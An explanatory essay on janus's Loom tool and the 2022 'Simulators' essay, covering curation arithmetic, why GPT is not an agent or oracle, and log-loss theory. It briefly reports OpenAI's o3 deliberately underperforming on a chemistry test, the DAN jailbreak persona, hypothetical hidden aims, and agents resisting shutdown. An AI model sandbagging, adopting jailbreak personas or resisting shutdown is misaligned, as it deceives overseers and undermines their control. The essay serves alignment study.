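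Reynolds and McDonell found that when the interface made it easy to generate text but hard to edit it, people stopped writing and just picked from what the model offered. They compared this to playing an open-ended text adventure, which was fun and a quick way to explore alternatives, but poor design could damage users' feeling that the work was theirs. So they added features that gave people more to do. Users had been keeping good passages in a separate text file, so they added floating notes that did not belong to any point in the tree. They also let a node have several parents, so that two storylines could lead to the same scene, or a story about time travel could loop back on itself.

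The testers were surprised at how easily they could keep a long story consistent, even though GPT-3's input could hold only the last part of it. Reynolds and McDonell explained this by interpretational multiplicity. If the input doesn't show whether the king died in chapter two, he will be dead in some continuations and alive in others. A user who remembers the chapter can keep the story consistent by picking one that fits.

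### The arithmetic of curation

A person who picks continuations adds information to the text without typing anything. Suppose a user generates five continuations at each of ten steps and keeps one each time. The full tree would have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 paths from root to tip, but the program generates only 50 short pieces, as much text as five complete paths. Each choice of one in five contributes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so the ten choices contribute about 23 bits.

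| Method | Text generated, in complete rollouts | Information from choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first rollout | 1 | 0 bits |
| Keep the best of five complete rollouts | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Choose among five pieces at each of ten steps | 5 | 23.2 bits |
| Choose among twenty pieces at each of ten steps | 20 | 43.2 bits |

For the same amount of generated text, choosing piece by piece therefore gives the user ten times as much influence, measured in bits, as choosing among finished texts. These figures are maximums for choosing alone, since a user who picks at random contributes nothing and a choice among five near-copies contributes almost nothing. Any edits the user makes add further influence.

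A person who selects among a program's outputs can supply all the knowledge in the resulting text. For example, a program might answer a ten-question test at random, with five possible answers to each question. If it generates five different answers to each question and someone who knows the subject picks the correct ones, the test will be perfect, although the program has no knowledge of the subject. Those ten choices supply about 23 bits of information. Gwern's maxim that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge therefore holds only if whoever picks the sample isn't using the same knowledge to pick it.

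The effect on quality is just as large. If 30 per cent of GPT-3's continuations are good, and each step is independent, an unaided rollout is good at all ten steps about once in 170,000 tries (0.3¹⁰). Five tries yield at least one good continuation 83 per cent of the time, as with retries in AI Dungeon. A user who sees five continuations per step will therefore get through all ten steps about 16 per cent of the time. With ten continuations per step, the user will succeed about 75 per cent of the time.

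The steps in a real rollout are not independent, which makes the comparison harder. GPT-3 tends to match the quality of the text so far, so a good choice at step one improves the options at step two. Curated text therefore partly reflects how the model continues a better prompt than it would have written itself. But picking one of five samples makes any particular continuation at most five times as likely, so ten steps can make a given text at most about 9.8 million times as likely. As with a lucky answer in AI Dungeon, a striking passage from Loom shows only that the model could produce it.

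Choosing among a model's continuations is also less useful when they resemble one another. Astral Codex Ten reported that an older GPT-3 gave varied answers when asked for a random number, while InstructGPT, a version further trained with human feedback, almost always answered 63. This lack of variety helps to explain why Loom's users have preferred base models.

### How janus reported curation

The best-known text written with Loom at the time was a continuation of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a popular fan fiction. In it, Professor Quirrell explains a kind of magic for making books that contain many possible stories, and Harry begins to suspect how such a book works. Some of the dialogue reads like a character's description of GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten called the text a "rigged demo" because janus had worked through many branches and chosen a favorite, and the article then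 quoted only the best parts.

janus had an explanation for such scenes that didn't require the model to be aware of anything. They usually began with a mistake, such as a woman in a Victorian story taking out a mobile phone. GPT-3 then had to continue a text in which that had happened, and since a human author might do it on purpose in a story about a dream or a simulation, the characters would start to discuss whether their world was real. Repetition could have a similar effect. GPT-3's training data included discussions of GPT-2, often with samples that repeated themselves, so after repeating a line many times GPT-3 sometimes remarked that the text came from a language model. Each step is an ordinary prediction, and a person looking for strange scenes can use Loom to follow them further.

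janus also wrote a post on measuring curation. According to *loom*, a page of notes on the program, the measure depends on the number of options at each choice and the number of choices, the same two quantities as in the calculation above.

In a note, janus disclosed that code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, had written *Language Ex Machina* about a year earlier. The note was hidden so that people could read the essay first. janus had supplied the first heading as a prompt, curated the output on Loom, and made occasional small edits. Some readers had already guessed that a model wrote the essay. Its links led nowhere, it included a fake quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman, and one passage described ancient Greeks training a goose to peck at numbered tokens.

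janus asked readers to trust that everything in the essay was there for a reason, since it was "not raw but curated model output". One commenter refused. He called most of the essay fog, and complained that if he found its ideas doubtful he could not even be sure that janus's explanations had a human author. Another commenter admired it but concluded that a human had been the main source of the art, by choosing the subject and judging every continuation. janus agreed. They wrote that the essay's content was "very much due to me, even though I wrote almost none of the words", and that most of its ideas were their own or too close to their own to be an accident, although they had never told the model about them.

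## The 2022 essay "Simulators": why GPT is not an agent, oracle, tool or genie

janus first tried to get GPT-3 to write the essay about what GPT-3 was. They gave it an early outline, but in the end wrote most of the text by hand and spliced in a few of the model's passages, marked as such. *Simulators*, by janus (2022), appeared on 2 September on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a companion site for alignment researchers. janus was working at Conjecture at the time, and Conjecture put a copy on its own website. They planned it as the first of a series, but warned that they didn't know how many more posts they would publish.

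In the essay, janus used "GPT" to mean any transformer (the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3) trained to predict the next token. They asked what such a model would become if its predictions kept improving, and found that almost nobody else had. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had trained small networks that wrote imitation Shakespeare one letter at a time. When janus asked whether he had ever thought about what would happen if language modeling really worked, Karpathy said no.

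Someone outside the field had already said in an online question that they could not see in GPT-3 the things alignment writers discussed, such as an AI's goals, its ability to deceive, and whether it was a tool or an oracle. janus answered that much of the older work did apply to GPT, once people had worked out what its terms referred to. janus then considered whether GPT fit each of the old categories in turn.

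The arguments all apply only if the model has learned the aim that its training rewarded, which here is predicting text. Alignment researchers call such a model inner-aligned. Training might instead produce a model with some other aim that happens to yield good predictions. janus stated the condition of inner alignment in the summary and again in a footnote, and it matters most for the argument about agents.

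### Agent: the network and the characters it writes

janus accepted that a capable agent would be dangerous. They were less sure that the first powerful AI would be one, because by 2022 the systems that drew the most attention had learned by predicting data, and could do things, such as writing prose, that reinforcement learning had barely touched.

The philosopher David Chalmers had expressed a similar doubt in 2020, shortly after GPT-3 came out. He wrote that GPT-3 did not seem to have goals beyond completing text, and that it was "more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents", or perhaps an engine that could drive many agents. In that case, he suggested, perhaps the systems it drives should be assessed for agency or consciousness. OpenAI had earlier called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because of its style, whereas Chalmers was writing about goals.

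janus relied on the same distinction. Suppose GPT-3 is writing a scene in which a detective waits outside a bank while a thief inside plans her escape. The detective's lines are those of a man who wants to catch her, and the thief's are those of a woman who wants to get away. Two paragraphs later a storm may ruin both plans, or the chapter may end and both characters may vanish from the text. It makes little sense to ask which of them has GPT-3's goal. With AlphaGo, people can use one name for the network and the player, because training shaped the network to win and the player tries to win. janus thought that theorists had extended this to all AI without noticing that it was an assumption.

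Players of AI Dungeon had seen characters dissolve in this way, and the observation holds for base models. But there could still be a single aim behind the characters, just as a novelist with one aim can write people who want opposite things. janus acknowledged that an implied author with its own intentions seems to direct the characters in a story. But the implied author also changes with the prompt, since a text that opens as a contract has a different one from a text that opens as a ghost story. To address whether any aim stays the same across all prompts, janus turned to how GPT learns.

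### Why training doesn't reward steering

In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what happens after the program acts. GPT's training program instead compares the model's prediction with the actual next token in a text somebody has already written, then moves on to the next position in that text, whatever the model predicted.

Suppose a certain passage continues with token A in half the training texts and with token B in the other half. After A, the next token is always the same. After B, it is one of a hundred equally likely tokens, so even a perfect model has a loss of 4.6 there. A system optimising for easy predictions would steer towards A. The model can't do this during training, because B appears half the time whatever it predicts, and the average loss on the later token stays at 2.3. It can change only its loss on the choice between A and B, which is lowest, at 0.69, when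 it gives each a probability of one half. Giving A a probability of 0.9 raises that loss to 1.20 without lowering the loss on the later token. If a developer instead let the model write the text itself and scored it on how predictable the result was, the model would do best by writing A every time.

A predictor also differs from an agent in simpler cases. If six in ten chess players open with one move and four in ten with another, the best prediction gives the moves probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, while a player who wants to win should choose the better move. Many training exercises, such as predicting the year in a timestamp, involve nobody's goal.

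Adam Jermyn, an alignment researcher, asked in the comments whether a model might still accept a slightly worse prediction now to make a later one easier. janus replied, in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, by distinguishing the model's internal computation from its output. When a transformer predicts the fiftieth token, it can look up numbers it computed while reading the tenth. Training therefore adjusts the computation at the tenth token partly to help with the fiftieth, perhaps making the prediction of the eleventh less accurate. Training does not adjust the output to help later predictions, because the model's prediction never becomes part of the training text.

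janus added that incentives in training are not strict constraints on what the model computes. Nobody understood the inside of GPT well enough to guarantee that it had no preferences about the effects of its words. Jermyn took the same view, and thought that a trained model might still generalize in a bad way, for example by trying to make its own prophecies come true. So janus had shown that training gives GPT no reason to become an agent that steers its text. This is evidence against there being one, but whether other aims could form inside a predictor remained an open question, and janus listed it as one.

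The argument does not apply to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces samples, another tries to tell them from real data, and the first is trained to fool the second. janus mentioned a GAN for anime drawings that always posed its characters with their hands out of sight. Hands are hard to draw, and hiding them helped the network avoid detection. Because a GAN is judged on samples it produces itself, it can learn to avoid difficult ones. janus worried that a text GAN might likewise steer conversations away from subjects that would reveal it wasn't human, and was willing to call such a system an agent that wants to play its role accurately.

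One commenter asked why janus was so confident that reinforcement learning creates agents. janus needed only the weaker claim that reinforcement learning, unlike next-token training, can reward a system for the effects of its actions. The commercial models of 2025 and 2026 differ from GPT-3 in this respect because they get the feedback that janus said GPT had never received. Their developers start with a predictor, let it write whole solutions or take many steps with a computer, score the results, and adjust it to score higher.

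An AI can also do as much damage as an agent without being one. janus cited Veedrac, another writer on the forum, who had pointed out that a model like GPT can produce output that works like the plan of an agent that kills people, even if the model doesn't care about the consequences. One passage in the essay describes a prompt that casts the model as a smuggler carrying radioactive material, and the model works out whom to contact, whom to bribe and how to get a visa. If a person or program carries out the plan, it can do harm even though the network doesn't want anything.

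### Gwern's role-player

Gwern had suggested a way to keep thinking of GPT as an agent, remarking in EleutherAI's chat group that long-time users come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing many roles. On this view, a single constant desire explains why GPT's characters keep changing. Many users would have recognized this impression of GPT.

janus replied under the heading "Roleplay sans player". The section opens with the story in which Napoleon asks the astronomer Laplace why his book on the universe never mentions its creator, and Laplace answers that he had no need of that hypothesis. For janus, describing GPT this way was like describing physics as an agent that only cares about making the universe obey the laws of physics. The description fits every observation, but adds somebody who does no work in the explanation.

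It also suggests doubtful predictions. An agent that valued accurate text prediction should want several things:

- text that is easier to predict, and would therefore write dull or repetitive passages or try to get easier prompts;
- more skill at predicting, and would therefore improve itself if it could;
- to go on predicting, and would therefore resist being switched off.

These are ordinary cases of instrumental convergence. janus had heard several people suggest the first about GPT, but had seen no evidence for any of them.

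GPT-2's frequent repetition, which annoyed players of AI Dungeon, does not show that it was an agent trying to make its text predictable, because ordinary prediction also explains it. A line that has already appeared three times in a text is likely to appear a fourth time, so a predictor can drift into a loop. As janus told Jermyn, GPT's training gives it no direct incentive to avoid such loops, since it never has to continue its own output during training. An agent that wanted predictable text would produce similar loops, because repetitive text is very easy to predict, but that explanation needs more assumptions.

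janus was careful not to attribute the stronger view to Gwern, and after talking to him added a footnote about what he had meant. His picture was closer to treating physics as an agent that minimizes free energy. Physicists can describe a piece of hot metal settling into a stable state as minimizing this quantity, without supposing that the metal wants anything. Some neuroscientists apply a related idea to living things, which reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense, either by correcting the prediction or by acting on the world.

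On this reading, Gwern's role-player has no hidden person behind it, so he and janus disagreed much less than the section suggests. But janus noted that Gwern's version might imply that a model good enough at predicting a changing world must learn the same sort of optimizing thought that agents use. If so, the danger people associate with agents could arise in an excellent predictor even if nobody had rewarded it for reaching goals. janus later wrote that they had not known this branch of neuroscience when writing the essay and had since incorporated it into their own view.

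### Oracle: likely answers and true answers

Alignment researchers tended to see GPT as a possible agent. In janus's view, the engineers who tested it treated it as an oracle without using the word. Their tests came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from questions that people have labelled with the correct answers. Such tests assume that the model was trained to give correct answers, and that each task ends once it has given one.

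The first assumption fails because next-token training rewards realistic text. If somebody asks GPT a question, the model predicts which token comes next in a document containing that question, and the document might continue with a mistake, a joke or more questions. janus didn't regard this as a fault, since a model that always had to tell the truth would be bad at writing fiction and imitating celebrities on Twitter.

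The difference between a true answer and a realistic one is measurable in the loss. Suppose that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis according to seven in ten of the pages that discuss the question, and doesn't according to the other three. The best predictor gives the myth a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of 0.61. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of 1.64, so training would push this second model towards the myth. Lin, Hilton and Evans's results on TruthfulQA suggest that this had happened to the larger models.

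janus conceded that in use GPT-3 looked very much like Bostrom's oracle. It sat behind OpenAI's API and produced text only when somebody sent it a prompt, and it usually kept no memory from one request to the next. They attributed this partly to how people had chosen to deploy it. A short program can send GPT-3's output back to it all day, and the result no longer looks like an oracle.

The strength of the objection depends on how "oracle" is defined. Astral Codex Ten, explaining the essay to a wider audience, introduced agent, genie and oracle as three possible "motivational systems", and GPT clearly doesn't have the motives of an oracle. Bostrom defines an oracle by its behavior: it only answers questions. A base model doesn't fully meet this definition either, because it may not answer, but a few solved examples in the prompt can bring it close. An assistant trained to answer truthfully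 comes closer to both definitions than GPT-3 did.

### nostalgebraist's complaint

janus, Gwern and a third heavy user of these models, who writes as nostalgebraist, had all complained that question-and-answer tests undersold them. nostalgebraist had called OpenAI's GPT-3 paper disappointing and then had to explain that this was no insult to the model. It was as if someone had met a superintelligent alien and told the world only that it had an IQ of about 100 when it took the test drunk, in the middle of eight games of chess.

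More precisely, janus complained that nobody had an "ecological" evaluation of language models, meaning one in which the model has an incentive to do as well as it can. A student usually wants to pass an exam, but a base model given an exam paper only predicts how the paper continues, and many exam papers continue with wrong answers. janus allowed one possible exception, which is to measure the model's loss on text it has not seen. This test has the same objective as training, but the score is hard to interpret, because a small fall in loss doesn't show whether the model has become better at medicine or at predicting punctuation.

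Like Gwern's maxim about sampling, this is a reason to treat a low score as a lower limit on ability, and janus thought that failing to do so would become more dangerous as models improved. It doesn't answer Marcus and Davis's point about reliability, though, since a model that performs badly whenever people consult it is a poor adviser, even if it could do better. The complaint about tests is also somewhat weaker now, because developers reward models for correct answers, which makes trying hard on a test closer to what they learned to do. Still, OpenAI's o3 planned to fail part of its chemistry test, which shows that a model can lack an incentive to do well.

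### Benchmarks that stop after one answer

The second assumption was that a task ends with the answer. A supervised program that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative" works for one step, because its label can't usefully be fed back to it as a new review. GPT both takes in and produces text, so every output makes a new input. The division between question and answer in GPT's training is also arbitrary, because the word "answer" in janus's example sentence is the token to predict in the first exercise and part of the question in the next three.

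Tests that check one short answer therefore miss what GPT can do when it writes more text before answering. janus described the general problem as finding a prompt that makes GPT write a good question, which leads it to write another, until one produces the right answer. The gain Kojima and colleagues measured from adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt supports this.

janus thought that picturing GPT as an oracle misled alignment researchers in a similar way. One idea in circulation was to ask a future GPT for the solution to the alignment problem as people would describe it 2,000 years from now. Even if a perfect predictor would give a useful reply, a real one would have to produce the finished article from its first sentence onward. Articles present conclusions in an order that suits readers, which is seldom the order in which anybody could discover them. As Reynolds and McDonell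 had warned, a model that states its answer first will then justify it. janus preferred to prompt GPT with the opening of an investigation.

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, had raised a difficulty with both approaches. If somebody asks a model trained on many medical textbooks for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it will repeat what people have written about curing Alzheimer's. To find something new, it has to search. janus answered that large models probably do some searching internally, and that a cure might follow easily for a model that had absorbed enough human knowledge, even if a person would need many steps to reach it. Steiner replied that something in the simulation would then be finding the cure. He thought that simulating a person who writes a diary is safe, but that a process that quickly finds cures for Alzheimer's is not a human being, and that nobody had checked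 what else it might do. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2012 objection to tools. GPT may not be an oracle, but using it as one for very hard questions raises the same problem.

### Tool and genie

janus spent little time on these two, and GPT-3 wrote the main passage on tools. The argument there is that GPT can do a tool's work, such as writing code or suggesting ideas, although, unlike a specialized tool, it "wasn't optimized to do anything specific at all".

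This argument works against janus's definition of a tool as a system built for one task, but less well against older definitions. A base model fits Bostrom's, since nobody designed it to pursue goals. Karnofsky's tool, like GPT, displays its result and stops, but it ranks actions by how well they serve a purpose, while GPT ranks tokens by how likely they are. The user's purpose affects GPT's ranking only through the prompt.

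janus applied the same reasoning to genies. Their examples were InstructGPT and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. Following instructions, they argued, is one of the many patterns in human writing, and GPT can continue that pattern as it can continue any other. For a base model this is right, and it explains why a command sometimes gets another command in reply. InstructGPT is a harder case, because OpenAI had trained it to obey.

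Whether such training only selects a behavior the base model already had depends on the details, which janus discussed in reply to a comment. Developers often include a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the base model's. If training runs to completion, the new probability of a text *x* is

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *p* is the base model's probability, *r* the reward, *β* the weight of the penalty, and *Z* the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the chance that a human judge approves of the text. With *β* = 1 the formula is then Bayes' rule, and the new model writes what the base model would write, given that the judge approves.

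If the base model obeys a certain command one time in five, and the judge approves of 90 per cent of obedient replies and 30 per cent of the others, the new model obeys 43 per cent of the time with *β* = 1 and 69 per cent of the time with *β* = 0.5. janus reported that Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001, which is like counting the judge's approval a thousand times, and at that weight the model would obey practically always. Developers stop long before training is complete, so the formula doesn't describe real models exactly. Even so, such a model no longer needs particular prompts to make it obey. janus quoted with enjoyment a comment that described the resulting character as a slavishly obedient clerk, brainwashed into dullness.

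### Behavior cloning and the Decision Transformer

The last category, behavior cloning, came from machine learning. It means training a program to copy a skill from records of somebody using it, such as learning to steer from recordings of a driver. GPT learns from records of people writing, so the name seems to fit, and janus accepted it with the qualification that GPT clones the behavior of a whole universe of writers and events, while the term usually suggests a single demonstrator.

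janus thought that saying GPT has copied many people and that the prompt selects one still left out too much. Most prompts that GPT continues sensibly never occurred in its training data. Language lets people combine familiar parts into new situations. A thousand kinds of person, a thousand places and a thousand predicaments make a billion scenes, and a model that has learned how the parts combine can continue scenes nobody has written. The prompt also grows with every token, so it can't select a person once and leave them fixed.

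janus further argued that a copy can outdo the people it copies, and this is where the essay made a factual mistake. The example was the Decision Transformer, a model that learns to predict sequences of situations, actions and scores from recorded attempts at a task. To use it, a person puts a high score in the prompt, and the model continues with actions that would be likely to precede such a score. janus wrote that it had matched the best methods of learning from recorded data even though its training data were random attempts.

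A researcher who had run the experiment corrected this in the comments. The original paper used random data only for a toy problem. On a standard set of simulated movement tasks, a Decision Transformer trained on random data performed about 4 per cent as well as one trained on data that included expert attempts. The researcher also disputed janus's claim that predictive models had reached the state of the art in games, because in the study janus cited, a reinforcement learning method trained on one Atari game beat a Decision Transformer trained on many. janus promised to correct the post, but the sentence about random data was still there more than two years later.

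The principle holds in small cases. If one recorded walker went from A to B to C, and another from D to B to the goal, a model that has learned the single steps can produce a route from A through B to the goal, which neither walker took. Random attempts at a hard task contain few useful steps to combine, which probably explains the 4 per cent. A model trained on the whole web may still capture more knowledge than any one writer has, because it is trained to predict text by both surgeons and lawyers, but the Decision Transformer gives little reason to think it will be better at surgery than surgeons.

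For a base model, the case against each category comes down to this:

| Category | What it assumes | Where GPT departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The system chooses its outputs for their effect on a goal | Training never scored the effects of its outputs, and characters with opposite goals can share one text |
| Agent that only wants to play roles | One constant desire lies behind all the characters | Prediction explains the role-playing without the desire, and janus had seen no sign of GPT protecting its ability to predict |
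| Oracle | The system aims at true answers to separate questions | Training rewarded likely text, true or false, and each output can become the next input |
| Tool | Its makers built it for a specific task | Its makers trained it on text of every kind, and the prompt supplies the task |
| Genie | The system carries out a command and then waits | It may continue the command instead of obeying it, unless further training has taught it to obey |
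| Behavior cloning | The system copies one demonstrator's skill | It learned from many writers and can continue situations that none of them described |

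## The 2022 essay "Simulators": the rule and the characters it produces

After rejecting the older categories, janus needed a word for something that plays roles with no actor behind them. They chose "simulator", which had come to them during hours of generating text with GPT-3. In the essay, a simulator is any model, such as GPT, that is trained to predict data and can be run forward to generate more of it. The data might be text, code, images or the states of a game, and the type of network doesn't matter.

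janus tried the name out on GPT. They wrote a list that defined agents, oracles, genies and tools, added the heading "Simulators", and let the model continue. It defined a simulator as a system whose only objective is realism, though it might generate agents and oracles along the way. This was roughly what janus meant. But the four earlier definitions had already set the pattern, so the test is weak evidence of how other readers would understand the word.

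### A rule and the things that obey it

The word "simulator" implies a comparison to physics. Someone who simulates the solar system starts with the positions and speeds of the planets, applies the laws of motion to find the positions and speeds a moment later, and repeats. The state changes at every step, but the laws stay the same. With GPT, the state is the text so far, and the trained network plays the role of the laws. Each new token extends the text, and the same network then processes the longer text.

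In a later comment, janus gave the name "progenesis principle" to the idea that any predictive model can also generate, if someone samples from its predictions and feeds each sample back as though it had really happened. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generated text this way in 1948, using statistics on which letters tend to follow which.

The essay's clearest example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It uses a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. One pattern of five living cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. The rule covers only a cell and its neighbors, not gliders, so a glider's movement is not evidence that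 the rule has a goal of moving diagonally. The rule also stays the same when a glider runs into another pattern and disappears.

In janus's terms, the rule is the simulator and the glider is a simulacrum. janus admitted in a separate note that people use "simulacrum" loosely. Physically, a simulacrum is a string of text, but people usually mean a particular character in the text. If GPT writes a scene with Eliezer Yudkowsky and then one without him, the simulated Yudkowsky has ended even though the text continues.

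A simulacrum doesn't have to be a person. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023), a symposium paper that adopts the essay's vocabulary, contrasts a description of a quiet forest with a speech in favor of recycling. The forest has no goal, while the speaker is trying to change what the audience does.

The word can also refer to a character that appears in more than one text. For example, users invented DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", to get ChatGPT to ignore its restrictions. janus noted that people used the name both for the DAN in one conversation and for the character that many users kept rewriting.

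### LaMDA and the student who fails a test

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's conversational model LaMDA had become sentient, and Google put him on leave. The essay quotes his explanation that LaMDA was not a chatbot: "It is a system for generating chatbots." Lemoine described LaMDA as a sort of hive mind of all the chatbots it could create. He thought some of them knew about the larger society they lived in, while others were barely more intelligent than an animated paperclip.

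janus presented this as an expression of confusion. Lemoine had separated the system from its characters, as the essay does, but he then made the system into another mind. Two of LaMDA's chatbots share a network, but the text of one conversation doesn't reach the other unless somebody copies it across, so ordinarily they have no society to know about. A chatbot may still claim to belong to one, because that is a plausible line for a chatbot in a story.

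Bereska and Gavves draw a different lesson from the episode, in which the character persuaded a person that it was sentient and asked him for help getting out. They conclude that a character can affect the world through the people who read its words, even if the network has no wishes.

The essay uses a school test to show why the distinction between the rule and its characters matters for measuring ability. When a student gets a question wrong, her brain and pen have obeyed the laws of physics, but nobody says that the laws of physics got the question wrong. Another student, under the same laws, gets it right. janus thought that testers who wrote "GPT-3 cannot do this" were often blaming the rule for a character's failure. They had tried only one or a few of the vast number of characters that might have attempted the question, and were unlikely to have found the best one.

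In reply to a reader who liked this example, janus gave a second one. An imaginary machine takes a picture and opens a window onto a parallel world that starts from that picture. If the people in the window do something stupid, janus wrote, the obvious response is to try a picture more likely to have clever people in it.

The comparison with physics has a weakness, which janus partly conceded by saying that laws and states have different roles in physics and in GPT. The student's knowledge of chemistry is stored in her brain, which is part of the state, and the laws of physics contain no record of it. But if a user gives GPT the words "Professor Lin, a chemist, explained that", almost everything the professor then explains comes from the network's parameters, which are part of the rule. A network trained on text with no chemistry in it would produce a professor who knew no chemistry from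 the same words. So it makes sense to ask what GPT has learned, but not what gravity has learned. The comparison is a good reason not to judge the network by one character's answer, but it doesn't show that only the characters have knowledge.

### What log loss rewards

janus called the training goal the simulation objective, which means matching the probabilities of the training data. That log loss rewards this can be proved in a few lines. Suppose that after a certain context the next token is *i* with true probability *p*ᵢ, and the model gives it probability *q*ᵢ. The loss is −ln *q*ᵢ whenever token *i* appears, so the expected loss is

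*L* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ splits this into two parts:

*L* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

The first part is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token really is. Nothing the model does can change it. The second part is the divergence between the data and the model. To see that the divergence can't be negative, take the fact that ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, with equality only at *x* = 1. Put *x* = *q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ, multiply by *p*ᵢ, and add up over the tokens:

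Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) ≤ Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) = 1 − 1 = 0

The left side is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is zero or more. It is zero only when *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ for every token, and the loss is then at its minimum.

Suppose two tokens are possible, with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows the expected loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Probability the model gives the first token | Expected loss | Loss above the entropy |
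|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

The loss rises quickly as a model becomes overconfident. A model that gave the first token a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss the first time the second token appeared.

Statisticians call a score like this a proper scoring rule, because an honest forecast gets the best expected result. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the model instead earned points equal to the probability it gave the actual token, its expected score in this example would be 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*. This is highest at *q* = 1, so the model would do best by claiming certainty.

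Suppose one slot machine pays a coin on 70 per cent of pulls and another pays on 30 per cent. An agent that maximizes reward and knows these odds should always pull the first, for an average of 0.7 coins per pull. If it divided its pulls 70 to 30, it would average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Once the agent knows the odds, uncertainty about each pull gives it no reason to choose at random, whereas log loss trains a predictor to match its probabilities to the frequencies in the data.

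The result for single tokens extends to whole texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the model matches the data at every step, its rollouts are statistically indistinguishable from texts in the data. But small errors add up. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats after 1,000 tokens, which makes a typical real text of that length about 22,000 times likelier under the true probabilities than under the model's. This is one reason a model whose individual predictions look nearly perfect can still wander in a long story.

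### From examples to a law

The derivation assumes that the model can learn the true probabilities. With unlimited examples of every context, it could learn them by counting which token came next. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ contexts of ten tokens, and nearly all of them occur nowhere on the web. The model therefore has to find regularities that also apply to contexts missing from its training data. janus compared this to physicists looking for laws that cover all events after seeing only a small sample, and expected training to push GPT towards something like the physics of text.

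The formula supports only part of this, since it identifies the best probabilities but not how a network will calculate them. Bereska and Gavves go further than janus. Their "simulator hypothesis" is that sufficiently strong training will make a model simulate the processes that caused the text, so predicting a conversation may require simulating the speakers' thoughts. This might be true of some conversations, but it doesn't follow from log loss, and critics later focused on this missing step in the argument.

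janus also explained why simulated people might arrive sooner than futurists had expected. The usual assumption was that someone would first have to copy a human brain in detail. GPT imitates people from records of what they wrote, and it fills in details only when the text needs them, as a video game draws only the part of the world the player is looking at. A room in a story may have no particular wallpaper until somebody mentions it. This saves an enormous amount of computation, provided the model understands meaning well enough to fill in something sensible.

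janus saw two reasons why better prediction might never produce general intelligence. Some of the necessary predictions could be too hard for networks of this kind to learn, however large they became. Or the entropy of the text could be too high, leaving the model too little information to learn what it needed. janus did not claim to have ruled out either possibility, but had seen too little evidence for them to stop worrying that better prediction would lead to general intelligence.

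### The prediction orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. A very clever machine, for example, might care only about making paperclips. In "Simulators", janus derived a version for predictors, the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. The argument adds to Bostrom's the premise that agents are predictable in principle.

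Training makes a model better at prediction, which may or may not serve the goals of the characters it produces. A model trained on the chess games of both beginners and grandmasters gets better at predicting the beginners' blunders as well as the grandmasters' good moves, so its imitation of a beginner doesn't get better at chess. Bereska and Gavves point out that a hero's enemies make a story easier to predict, since stories usually have them, but are bad for the hero. Similarly, a model of fiction will write an ambitious villain's clever plan and then the mistake that ruins him.

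The limit on skill is part of the thesis, though Bereska and Gavves omit it in their restatement. A comment under the essay illustrates it. The commenter had given GPT-3 the first two moves of a chess game, and the model wrote out more than thirty further moves. The commenter thought the play was excellent for a while but noticed that the later moves were illegal. The illegal moves began as early as the thirteenth turn, when Black's queen moved to a square that Black's own bishop still occupied. Even when imitating a strong player, GPT-3 could keep track of the board only as well as its own abilities allowed.

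The thesis also assumes that the trained network pursues the training objective, as janus noted in a footnote. If training instead produced a network with a hidden aim, that network might write characters who served the aim, and their goals would no longer be independent of the network's. The open questions janus listed at the end of the essay include how to test for this.

This independence is not necessarily reassuring. If the model can simulate an agent with any goal, it can simulate one with a dangerous goal, and a more powerful model can simulate a more capable agent.

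### Why prediction gives no reason to seek power

The essay's most hopeful claim is that GPT's training does not directly encourage instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with almost any goal to gather resources and avoid being switched off. janus borrowed a distinction from ethics between deontological rules, which judge an action in itself, and consequentialist rules, which judge it by its results. Log loss is deontological in this sense, because it compares each prediction with a token that somebody has already written. Power is useful to a system trained on the consequences of its actions, but GPT's predictions during training do not affect the text that follows.

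Alignment researchers already had a related idea called myopia, or short-sightedness. A system scored on a whole year may do better by spending the first month acquiring money or influence, but this doesn't help a system scored only on the next moment. GPT's predictions are an extreme case because each one is scored on a single token. GPT still has to consider the future. To continue "She packed her thickest coat because", it has to work out where the woman is probably going, but only to predict the next word.

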